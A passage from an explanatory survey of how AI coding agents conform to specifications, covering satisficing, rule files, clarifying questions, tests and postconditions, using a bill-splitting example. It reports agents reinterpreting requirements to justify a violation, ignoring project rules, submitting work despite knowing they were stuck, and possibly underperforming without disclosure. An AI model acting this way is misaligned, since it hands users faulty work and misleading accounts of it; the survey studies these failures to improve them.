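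The agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which meets the requirement. But `c` would then lose its original error message, which the agent wanted to keep although the task did not ask for it. So it merged the new data with the whole original input, which lets the new value of `a` overwrite the old one. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" and then reinterpreted the requirement to allow it. The program failed two of 69 tests. A corrected version preserved `a` and kept the error message for `c`, so the two aims did not conflict.

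To find more cases, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before they wrote code and asked where they had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. They used the 113 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 cases of satisficing in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 227 in 105 tasks.

| Reason for the choice | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
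| The requirement can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some situations it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

These counts cover what agents reported before coding, not violations in finished programs. They include cases where the agent was still undecided, and the question may have prompted some of the reports.

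A remedy called SatisFix starts with the same question. The question is worded as if it came from the project's maintainers, who might revise the task description, so the agent can report a choice without treating it as a mistake. The next message tells the agent that the maintainers did not send the first one and that the task has not changed. The agent must then check every reported choice against the description before it writes the code. The table compares SatisFix with three existing self-correction methods, using GPT-5.6-Luna on DeepSWE with four runs each.

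| Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.3% | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM, which checks the output against each requirement | 44.3% | $0.65 |
| ProgCo, which runs a verification program the model writes | 46.2% | $0.81 |
| Self-Refine, which has the model criticise and revise its output | 46.2% | $2.02 |
| SatisFix | 50.2% | $0.90 |

SatisFix also raised the rate from 53.3% to 57.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42.3% to 47.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. For the results in the table, the formula from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka implies that four runs are about enough to distinguish SatisFix from no correction, but that distinguishing it from Self-Refine would take about twelve.

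As the explanation predicts, the improvement occurred mostly on tasks where the agent reported satisficing. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the success rate rose from 47.1% to 55.7% on the 61 tasks of this kind, but only from 40.9% to 42.3% on the other 52. When asked directly to review its plan for mistakes, the agent solved 44.2% of the tasks in a single run, compared with 43.4% without correction. This fits the idea that an agent that has accepted its own reason once will accept it again. Reconsidering many choices at once may do harm, however. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more choices, its success rate was 44.4% with SatisFix and 54.2% without it.

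A model could also do weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it, which would be a departure due to neither chance nor ambiguity.

### Rules in project files

Many projects keep standing instructions for coding agents in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such files with the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents then made in 268 real repositories. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote scripts to check them where it could. Many instructions were excluded, some because a script couldn't check them. "Run the linter", for example, leaves no trace in the files. This left 2,053 instructions that had a script and at least one relevant commit.

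Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. Many instructions had just one relevant commit, so a mixed result was impossible for them. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% in either all of them or none. If agents had followed every instruction with the same 60% chance in each commit, that share would have been at most 9%.

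Some of this pattern may come from the scripts. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of them, only 71.3% implemented their instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A faulty script tends to make the same mistake on every commit, so it can make agents appear to always or never follow an instruction. The 37.3% is therefore an uncertain estimate of how many instructions agents ignore.

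GitHub Copilot followed an average of 66.0% of its instructions, Claude Code 52.2% and OpenAI's Codex 51.2%. The agents worked in different projects with different instruction files, so these averages do not show which agent would follow the same file best. Voria and colleagues tested no remedy, but suggest rewriting the instructions that agents ignore or enforcing them another way. If a script can reliably check a rule, a project could run that script on every commit and reject violations, so enforcement would not depend on the agent following the file.

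#### Obedience or habit

An agent that satisfies a rule might have done the same without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following a rule from default behavior by running tasks without the rule. They combined the results with earlier human-curated labels to identify rules that go against the models' defaults. They then tested twelve models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules.

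| Model | All rules | Rules that go against defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |

All twelve models did worse on the rules that opposed their defaults than on the full set of rules in the first column, by an average of 5.8 points. The opposing rules account for just over half of the verdicts in the full set, so the difference between them and the remaining rules is about 12 points.

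The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues used a different judge on a sample, its verdicts matched the original judge's only 62.1% of the time. The direction of the result is more certain, because it also appeared for all twelve models among the verdicts that simple programs could determine, where the average gap was 13.1 points. The agent is most likely to break the rules that change what it would otherwise do, which are also the rules most worth writing down.

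Huang and colleagues also tested whether it matters where a rule is written. In a pilot with nine older models, they put conflicting rules in two places and recorded which one the agent followed. Rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the project file and the user's message did equally well on average. All three usually prevailed over rules in tool descriptions, which in turn prevailed over rules in descriptions of reusable skills. The pilot used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and the overall order held exactly for only six of the nine models.

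The study's evidence concerns conflicting instructions, so it is a reason to keep an important rule out of a tool description if other instructions might contradict it. It does not show whether an agent is more likely to follow a rule in one place than in another when nothing contradicts that rule. The study also did not test whether moving a neglected rule would improve compliance.

### Requirements that change from round to round

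A specification can also change while the agent is working from it. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 26 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 rounds of instructions. A new round might extend the program, correct earlier behaviour or contradict a previous requirement. The agent continued from its own code, and the tests covered every requirement still in force. An attempt ended at the first failed round, and all later rounds counted as failures.

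For comparison, the researchers also tested each round separately, starting from a reference program that had completed the earlier rounds correctly.

| Model | Score continuing from its own code, best of four attempts | Score starting from correct code, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% |

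When the models continued from their own code, their average pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth. Shen and colleagues plausibly attribute much of the decline to problems that build up in the agent's code, but the scoring would produce a decline anyway. An agent with a constant 80% chance of passing each round would complete five in a row only 33% of the time.

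The effect of changing a requirement is clearer when comparing rounds at a similar stage. Among early rounds, models passed 43.2% of those that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that introduced a conflict. The difference shrank in later rounds. At every level of ability, most failures involved missing a requirement that was still in force. Models that lasted longer also failed by leaving old behaviour in place after a requirement had changed, or by breaking something that had worked before.

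The four tasks that kept their requirements in project files had an average score of 50.1%, compared with about 21% both for tasks that relied on brief follow-up messages and for tasks that gave detailed instructions in every round. These scores give no sign that changes are easier to miss when the requirements are in a document and not in the latest message. But four tasks are too few to show that documents help, especially since the tasks also differed in content.

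Shen and colleagues suggest running regression tests between rounds, keeping a summary of the requirements still in force, and searching the code for behaviour that later instructions have replaced. They did not test any of these measures.

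## Confirming the interpretation before the code is written

A misreading is easiest to correct before any code depends on it. The model can expose one early by asking a question, showing example results for the user to approve or reject, or stating the intended behaviour in a formal notation for the user to inspect.

For the bill-splitting pseudocode, a good question would be whether the shares must add up exactly to the bill, even if someone pays a cent more. A good example would be a bill of 100.00 split among three, which gives 33.33 each. A formal statement could require the shares to sum to the total. Any of these might remind the diners of the unwritten requirement, but only if the model picks the right point to raise and the diners respond correctly.

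### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a model would guess an unstated requirement wrongly with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and interrupting the user costs c. If the answer would settle the matter, asking pays when

p × L > c

If interrupting the user takes two minutes and a wrong program wastes 40, the model should ask whenever p, the probability that it has misread the request, is above 2/40, or 5%. It should therefore ask even when it is 90% sure of its interpretation. For a throwaway script that the user can correct in four minutes, the threshold is 50%. However, asking often fails to prevent the mistake. If it succeeds only with probability r, the model should ask when p × r × L > c, where L is the time a wrong program wastes and c is the time the interruption takes. With r = 0.3, the first threshold rises from 5% to about 17%.

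The loss from a wrong interpretation, L, is almost zero for diners when the question is who pays the leftover cent, but not for a company with thousands of invoices. Both need the shares to add up to the total, but the model is likely to underestimate p, the probability that it has misread the request on that point, because the pseudocode reads clearly. ClarifyGPT in effect estimates p by checking whether sampled programs disagree, so it asks no clarifying question when they all share a misreading.

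### Do models ask about the right things?

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 419 programming tasks based on LiveCodeBench. Two annotators had deleted one to three details from each task. For each deletion, they prepared a question that would recover the detail and took the answer from the deleted text. In each of up to six rounds, the model could either ask one question or write the program. GPT-4o compared the model's question with the prepared ones. If the question matched one of them, the model received the answer. Otherwise, the model was told that nothing was ambiguous on that point.

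The study scores questions from 0 to 1. Let hᵢ be 1 if the model's i-th question matches a prepared question it has not asked before, and 0 otherwise. The score is

Σᵢ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

divided by the highest value this sum could have reached with the same number of questions. If one detail is missing and the model asks about it second, the score is 1 / log₂ 3, or 0.63. The formula is lenient on models that stop early. One good question followed by a program earns full marks even if two more details are missing.

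| Model | Questions per task (1.65 needed) | Question score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% |

Most models asked too few questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than enough, but many were about the wrong things. Switching on reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask slightly fewer questions, at 0.24 per task. The best model asked about a single missing detail 30% of the time, and when two details were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of tasks.

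The type of missing detail also mattered. The table covers the five models that ran without reasoning.

| Missing detail | Example question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places? | Three models always asked |
| Units | Seconds or minutes? | Three models asked in 66.7% of cases |
| Membership of a collection | What makes an element active? | No model above 16.7% |
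| Comparison rules | How are ties broken? | No model above 12.5% |
| Order of events | Do updates happen one by one or all at once? | Three models never asked |

Some of these categories probably contain only a handful of cases, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that in the bill example a model would most readily ask how to round half a cent. That is a reasonable question about the pseudocode, but either answer leaves the restaurant a cent short on a bill of 100.

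Fang and colleagues sort the failed programs into crashes, wrong answers and programs that ran too slowly, and they attribute the failures to missing details. Two of their examples make this doubtful. One task describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and a model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack. The annotators had deleted only a remark that the stack never runs out and had left the mention of the 100 cards. Another task asks for a shortest palindrome that begins with a given string, and a model's program would turn ABC into ABCCBA instead of ABCBA. The annotators had deleted the sample but left the word "shortest". Both programs violated requirements that were still in the descriptions, so no question was needed. If other deletions were equally harmless, the low question scores exaggerate the problem.

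The effect on the finished code is also hard to measure. Each model's solve rate was 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points higher with the full descriptions than when it had to ask. But two of the rates for full descriptions are exactly 50.0%, which is impossible with 419 tasks, so the two conditions may have used different sets of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a fifth as many questions as DeepSeek-V3.2 and solved nearly as many tasks. It may have guessed well or seen the original problems in training, a risk that Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

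#### Recognising ambiguity on request

A model that seldom asks might still recognise an ambiguous description when told to look for one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested this with Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 Python tasks from HumanEval and BigCodeBench. For each task, DeepSeek-V3 wrote four versions with different kinds of ambiguity:

- **Lexical:** a word has two meanings, such as "pattern" for a piece of text or a regular expression.
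- **Syntactic:** the grammar allows two readings, as in "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", where "it" could be the sorted or the original list.
- **Semantic:** a whole phrase has two meanings, such as "remove duplicate occurrences".
- **Vague:** a necessary detail is missing.

People checked 1,312 of the 5,216 versions. The six models date from March 2023 to January 2025, so the results describe older models. Ambiguity lowered the pass rate on a single attempt by an average of 7.2 points. Much of that drop comes from GPT-4, which lost 27 to 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks regardless of the type of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10 there. Such a uniform loss looks more like a technical fault than a reaction to ambiguity. Without those results, the average drop is about 4.4 points.

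Some versions also gave the models no reason to ask. In one, the task is to return "the product of the digits" of a number, but the tests accept only the product of the odd digits. For 3526, the expected answer is 15, but any sensible reader would give 180.

When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether each description was ambiguous, only about half of the descriptions the models flagged were. Each ambiguous version was paired with one clear original, so a model that flagged everything would be right about as often. Claude 3.5 came close to this, flagging at least 94% of the descriptions with each kind of ambiguity and nearly as many of the originals. In the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks, it flagged 98% of the syntactically ambiguous descriptions but identified the source of the ambiguity in only 25%.

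The two studies used mostly different models, but together they suggest that the prompt largely determines how readily a model treats a description as ambiguous. Models that could go straight to code seldom asked clarifying questions, while models told to look for ambiguity reported it in almost every description. To save the user's time, a model has to separate the ambiguous descriptions from the clear ones, and neither prompt achieved that.

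A separate classifier could decide whether to ask the user for clarification. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) trained a small model to judge whether a prompt is clear enough to answer. If it is not, a second model asks questions, and the classifier judges the prompt again together with the answers. The classifier was right 73% of the time. Ten students compared 50 of the resulting conversations with answers to the original vague prompts, and rated the final answer after clarification as more correct in 66% of cases. The ordinary assistant received no extra information, so this result mainly shows that such information helps. Darji and Lutellier think unnecessary questions do little harm, but their system took an average of 133 seconds per prompt to write the questions, which is a long wait for a small request.

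### Asking during larger tasks

On a larger task, an agent may not discover what information is missing until it has started work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. Half the tasks involve changing code in real repositories, and half involve writing database queries. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those that targeted a missing piece. The table shows results for the repository tasks, with three attempts at each.

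| Model | Missing pieces recovered | Questions on target | Solved at least once when it had to ask | Solved at least once with all information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 2.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.3% | 67.3% |

The first two columns are recall and precision, which the study combines into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that recovers four of five missing pieces by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its score is 14.5%.

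Trinh and colleagues made the tasks deliberately harsh. They kept only those that models almost never solved without asking, so the agent could not rely on a good guess, as it often could in ordinary work. Overlooking a single piece was also enough to fail a task.

The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and acted confidently on wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it submitted its work even though its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck. On the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered more than half of the missing pieces but asked many poorly targeted questions. Training can improve this behaviour. After Qwen3 32B was trained with rewards for relevant questions and penalties for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

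Asking every question at the start would not have been enough. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 61% of the missing pieces when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the description alone.

#### Using the answers

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 100 projects based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork. An agent received an incomplete request, inspected the files and could question a simulated client without limit, then built the software without further help. The agent was instructed to clarify important details, so the study does not test whether agents ask without being told to. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test in 67% of projects. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 60%.

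For two of the models, Li and colleagues also varied the information available.

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing requirements. After the conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna still scored 26 points lower than it did with full requirements, and even with those it failed 25% of projects.

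A separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the client wanted, to test whether the agent had understood the client's replies. Depending on the model, the copy gave wrong answers about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its software failed the tests for it. Misusing the client's answers is therefore a fairly small problem for these models. They fail more often because they don't obtain the information or because they get the programming itself wrong.

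### When the user does not know the answer

The simulated users in all these experiments either had the answer or made one up. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, *HiL-Bench* and *SWE-Clar*, they answered from a written record, and in *SWE-Clar* a second model checked each reply for accuracy. Darji and Lutellier used a language model and point out that it may have lacked information about what the original prompt was meant to achieve.

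A real user may never have considered the point. The diners can probably decide that the shares should add up, but someone asked whether a web service should retry a failed payment may not know. If they guess, the guess would enter the specification as a firm requirement, and the model would be even less likely to question it. This lowers r in the inequality above.

In the Upwork conversations between people, Li and colleagues found that an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first request but raised later came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up after that. The records do not show whether the clients had known about these requirements from the start.

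### Approving or rejecting tests

TiCoder, a system first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), turns questions into tests:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs and tests from the description.
2. The software runs every test on every program.
3. It scores each test by dividing the smaller of two numbers, the programs that pass and the programs that fail, by the larger.
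4. It shows the user the test with the highest score, and the user answers that the result is right, wrong or undefined. In one version, the user can also supply the right result.
5. It removes the programs that contradict the answer and returns to step 3, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
6. It returns the approved tests and the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

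A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1 and removes half of them whatever the user answers.

Suppose ten programs follow the bill-splitting pseudocode, six rounding half a cent to the even digit and four rounding it up. For a bill of 100 split among three people, all ten return 33.33 each, so a test on that bill scores 0 and TiCoder ranks it last. A test that expects 0.12 each when two people split 0.25 scores 4/6. If the diners notice that these shares add up to only 0.24, they reject the test, and TiCoder discards the six programs that return 0.12. If it then shows them 0.13 each, they reject that too, because the shares add up to 0.26, and no programs are left. They then know that none of the ten was acceptable, although nobody had asked whether the shares should add up to the bill. But diners who think only about rounding might approve 0.12.

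In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried the method with 15 people, a mix of Microsoft staff and PhD students. Each participant did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task came with five programs, at most one of them correct, and the participant had to identify the correct one or report that there was none.

| Assistant | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
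|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asks whether two test results are right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asks for the results of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time are not. Both assistants that used tests significantly reduced the reported mental load.

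People made more mistakes when they had to supply a result than when they judged a proposed one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Such mistakes are hard to recover from because a wrong reply removes the correct program from consideration. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test.

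The study is small, and its design favours the method because the researchers chose tests that would remove one or two of the faulty programs and explained the tasks when participants had questions. It shows that tests help people recognise code that does what they already want, but provides less evidence about whether tests help them discover a requirement they had forgotten.

Larger experiments used the benchmark's reference program in place of a person. With GPT-4-turbo, the pass rate on MBPP rose from 69.8% to 80.7% after one simulated answer and 83.1% after five. TiCoder only chooses among the 100 candidate programs the model wrote for each task, and at least one candidate was correct for 86.9% of tasks, so the pass rate could not have risen above that.

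### Stating the behaviour formally

An approved test settles one input. A postcondition, which is a rule that must hold whenever a function finishes, applies to every input. For the bill in whole cents, a model might propose these:

```
assert len(shares) == n
assert sum(shares) == total
assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, judge such a rule first by its correctness and then by its strength. The rule is correct if a reference program satisfies it on every test input. Its strength is the share of faulty programs it rejects on at least one of those inputs. The table applies both measures to a bill of 10,000 cents split three ways.

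| Program returns | Number of shares | Sum | Difference of at most a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3334, 3333, 3333 (acceptable) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3333, 3333, 3333 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| 10000, 0, 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 5000, 5000 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Each rule rejects one of the three faulty programs, and together they reject all three. A rule copied from the pseudocode, requiring every share to equal the rounded quotient, would reject the acceptable program.

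Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions for the 164 HumanEval problems and tested these postconditions on faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, was correct 63% of the time when asked for a full postcondition and 77% when asked for a simple one. But the correct full postconditions rejected an average of 85% of the faulty programs, while the correct simple ones rejected only 52%. Postconditions that only checked the type of a result were common and weak.

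These scores require a reference program, which a user waiting for code does not have. Lahiri therefore recommends judging a specification by examples of inputs and outputs. The specification should accept every correct example and reject the same example with a wrong output. If the diners approve 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33 for the bill of 100, the software can change the first share to 33.33 and check that the specification rejects the result. The choice of change matters because moving the extra cent to another diner is also acceptable.

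A person who simply reads the rules can easily miss what they allow. For the request to remove duplicates, Endres and colleagues present this postcondition as the one that matches the programmer's intent:

```
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)
```

Requiring every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input rules out keeping one copy of a repeated number. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets this requirement, because there is nothing to check. Lahiri adds a second rule that every number occurring once in the input must appear in the result. He also describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but an automated check found that it too accepted an empty list.

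### What the user has to do

| Method | The user's task | How the missing cent could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Know or decide a general rule | The model asks only about rounding |
| Judging a test result | Decide whether one result is acceptable | The example divides evenly, such as 100 among four |
| Supplying a test result | Work out the result | The user makes an arithmetic mistake |
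| Inspecting a formal statement | Understand a general rule and notice what it permits | The rule about the sum is absent |

Judging a result requires the least programming knowledge. In the experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues, judging a result significantly improved people's decisions, whereas supplying one only made the work feel easier. Judging suits functions whose results fit on a line, but it is much less practical for a web service with a database, where the user may need to understand a long sequence of events before judging the outcome. A question can cover such behaviour in a sentence, but the user then has to foresee its consequences.

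Formal statements demand the most, and Lahiri considers the problem of presenting them to users largely unexplored. They are most useful when somebody intends to check the code on every input, for example by proof, and has time to get the rules right. Even then, it is sensible to start with a few examples. The diners may not see what is missing from a page of assertions, but they would probably notice that three shares of 33.33 do not cover a bill of 100.

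## What tests and proofs establish

The usual way to check that a program conforms to its specification is to run it on a chosen input and compare the output with an expected answer. A passed test shows that the program is right for that input, provided the expected answer is right. More tests cover more inputs, but they don't help if all the expected answers share a mistake. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining the correct output the oracle problem.

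### Where the expected answers come from

Suppose a coding agent has translated the bill-splitting pseudocode into Python, working in whole cents, and wants to test the result. It could run the program on one bill and copy the output into a test:

```
assert split(10000, 3) == [3333, 3333, 3333]
```

The program is certain to pass, because the expected answer is its own output. The test has some use, since it will reveal any later change in behaviour, but it will also fail if someone corrects the error. If a programmer changes the code so that one diner pays 3,334 cents, an agent that edits code until every test passes might undo the correction.

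Working out the answer from the pseudocode would produce the same test, because the pseudocode requires equal shares. To expose the error, the tester needs a rule that comes from the diners, which they could have approved before any code existed:

```
assert sum(split(total, n)) == total
```

For 10,000 cents and three diners, the shares add up to 9,999, so the program fails. It also fails for every other bill that doesn't divide evenly. If n diners split a total of n × k + r cents, with r between 1 and n − 1, the shares either all round to k or all round to k + 1, so they add up to n × k or n × k + n, never to the total. With three diners, the program fails for about two thirds of all bills. But a tester who tried only 100.00 among four people and 60.00 among three would see no failure.

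When language models write tests for code they can see, they copy the expected answers from that code. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a model write tests for 24 faulty programs. When the model saw only the original request, its tests caught 7. When it also saw the faulty code, they caught none, because the model treated the faulty behaviour as intended. Tests written from a list of rules caught all 24, whether or not the model saw the code.

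### Property-based, differential and mutation testing

Property-based testing checks a general rule, such as the one about the sum, on many generated inputs. The tester supplies the rule and a way of generating inputs, and a library such as QuickCheck runs the tests. If an input breaks the rule, many of these libraries then look for a simpler input that also breaks it, a process called shrinking. In the bill example, a failure when splitting 83,617 cents among seven people might shrink to a failure when splitting 1 cent between two.

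The method finds errors that break the rule on many of the generated inputs. If a fraction f of inputs trigger the error, N independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. Three random bills split among three diners miss the rounding error about 4% of the time. A thousand random inputs would nearly always miss an error that affects one input in a million. The method also can't find errors whose results satisfy the rule, such as charging the whole bill to one diner.

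Differential testing runs two or more programs on the same inputs and looks for different outputs. It does not require expected answers, but someone has to decide which program is wrong when the outputs differ. Python and JavaScript translations of the pseudocode would differ when splitting 25 cents between two people, because the two languages round halves differently. When splitting 10,000 cents among three, they would give the same result, a cent short in total, so comparing them would miss the error. Comparing either with a program that hands out leftover cents would reveal it. The incoherence measure is a form of differential testing that compares samples from a single model, so it also misses mistakes the samples share.

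Mutation testing evaluates the tests instead of the program. A tool makes small changes to the code and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. Here is a correct way to split the bill:

```
base, extra = divmod(total, n)
return [base + (1 if i < extra else 0) for i in range(n)]
```

One mutant might replace the 1 with a 0, so nobody pays the leftover cents. If the only test splits 10,000 cents among four people, the mutant passes, which shows that no test covers a bill with a remainder. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

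A high mutation score shows that tests detect changes in the code, but their expected answers may still be wrong. Haeri and Ghelichi compared two sets of tests on 147 mutants. The set a model wrote without seeing the rules caught 95.9%, and the set written from the rules caught 93.9%. One function had to format a duration and leave out units that are zero, so an hour should appear as "1h". The tests written without the rules expected "1h 0m 0s". They caught every mutant of that function but also rejected the correct program.

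### Tests written from a list of rules

In their main experiment, Haeri and Ghelichi tested whether tests improve generated code because there are many of them or because their expected answers come from a specification. They wrote 18 small Python tasks whose requests leave out unusual cases. Each task also has about five rules that cover those cases, and a hidden set of tests that is broader than the rules. A model wrote a program from the request alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests without seeing the program, then repaired the program if it failed any of them. Haeri and Ghelichi used the hidden tests to evaluate the final program.

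Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs for the eight core tasks, and 30 of them were faulty. Each task had as many tests as rules, except in the second row of the table.

| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| The request, for twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| The request, with advice to cover invalid and unusual inputs | 18 of 30 | 60% |
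| The request and the rules, for one test per rule | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Ordinary tests written from the request did not change the share of correct programs, which was 38% without any tests. The content of the rules mattered much more than their form. Tests written from the same rules, given as a single paragraph, caught 27 faulty programs, but tests caught only 2 when the test writer had to plan its own list of behaviours from the request.

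One core task is to split an amount of money. A typical faulty program handed out the leftover cents correctly, unlike the bill-splitting pseudocode, but returned an empty list instead of the required error when there was nobody to share the money. Most of the other faults were also missing checks for invalid input.

Writing more tests from the request alone soon stopped helping. On six further tasks, published standards or common conventions determined how programs should handle unusual cases. One set of tests written from the request caught 9 of 29 faulty programs, two sets together caught 15, and eight sets still caught only 15. The missed faults included accepting internet addresses with leading zeros. Tests written from those standards and conventions caught all 29 faulty programs.

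The rules also prevented tests from rejecting correct programs. Haeri and Ghelichi had models rewrite functions from Python's standard library from incomplete requests, and used the real functions to determine the correct behavior. Tests written without the rules rejected correct programs in 68% of checks, because the test writer had guessed what the library does in unusual cases. With the rules, the rate was zero. An agent that repairs code until it passes tests written without the rules would turn correct programs into wrong ones.

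The headline comparison is less reliable than it appears in the table. When Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the test writing on the same core programs through another company's interface, Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 faulty programs without the rules. The rules improved detection by 0 to 50 percentage points, depending on which of six models wrote the tests.

The experiment also gave the rules only to the test writer. The model that wrote the code had to guess the missing behaviour until the tests supplied it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the information in the rules rather than from testing. Putting the rules in the original request might have prevented many of the faults with less work, but the study does not compare the two approaches.

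Its null results support this reading. On 24 HumanEval problems, whose descriptions leave out much less, five models wrote 360 programs, 22 of them faulty. Tests written from rules caught 13 of the faulty programs, and tests written without rules caught 14. On eight tasks with difficult algorithms but complete descriptions, all 45 valid programs were correct, so neither kind of test had any faults to find.

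Someone still has to write the rules. When a model derived them from the request, the tests caught only 47% of the faults, because the model mostly restated what the request covered. When the prompt also asked for error conditions, the tests caught every fault but rejected correct programs in 33% of checks. For example, the model invented a rule against lower-case letters for a function that reads Roman numerals. A person would have needed to add or correct only five of the 38 rules for the core tasks, but would have had to know how the program should behave in those five cases.

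### Thirty ways to ask for better testing

Many developers tell their agents to use a particular testing method. In the 2026 blog post *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Dan Luu tested whether this helps. Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, implement the Zstd compression format in Rust from its published standard. The standard is long and exact, so the task mainly tests whether the code conforms to it.

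Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt. One had no instructions about testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Use QuickCheck". Four more conditions gave the agent a skill, a file of instructions on how to test. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at very high effort, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test. On average, 63% passed at medium effort and 77% at very high effort.

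No instruction did much better than the others, and the plain prompt did well above average. The instruction to use test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a failing test before each piece of code, did worse than average. Luu read what the agents had done and found that they usually wrote ordinary tests and used the technique only superficially.

| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
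|---|---|
| Differential testing | 135 runs compared something, but none produced two complete implementations |
| QuickCheck | 63 runs checked only a single property |
| Fuzzing (testing with random inputs) | 10 runs generated well-structured inputs, and about half of those found real bugs |
| Test-driven development | 67 runs had a failing test before any substantial code, compared with none under the plain prompt |
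| Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for all inputs within limits | 1 run found a significant bug and fixed it |

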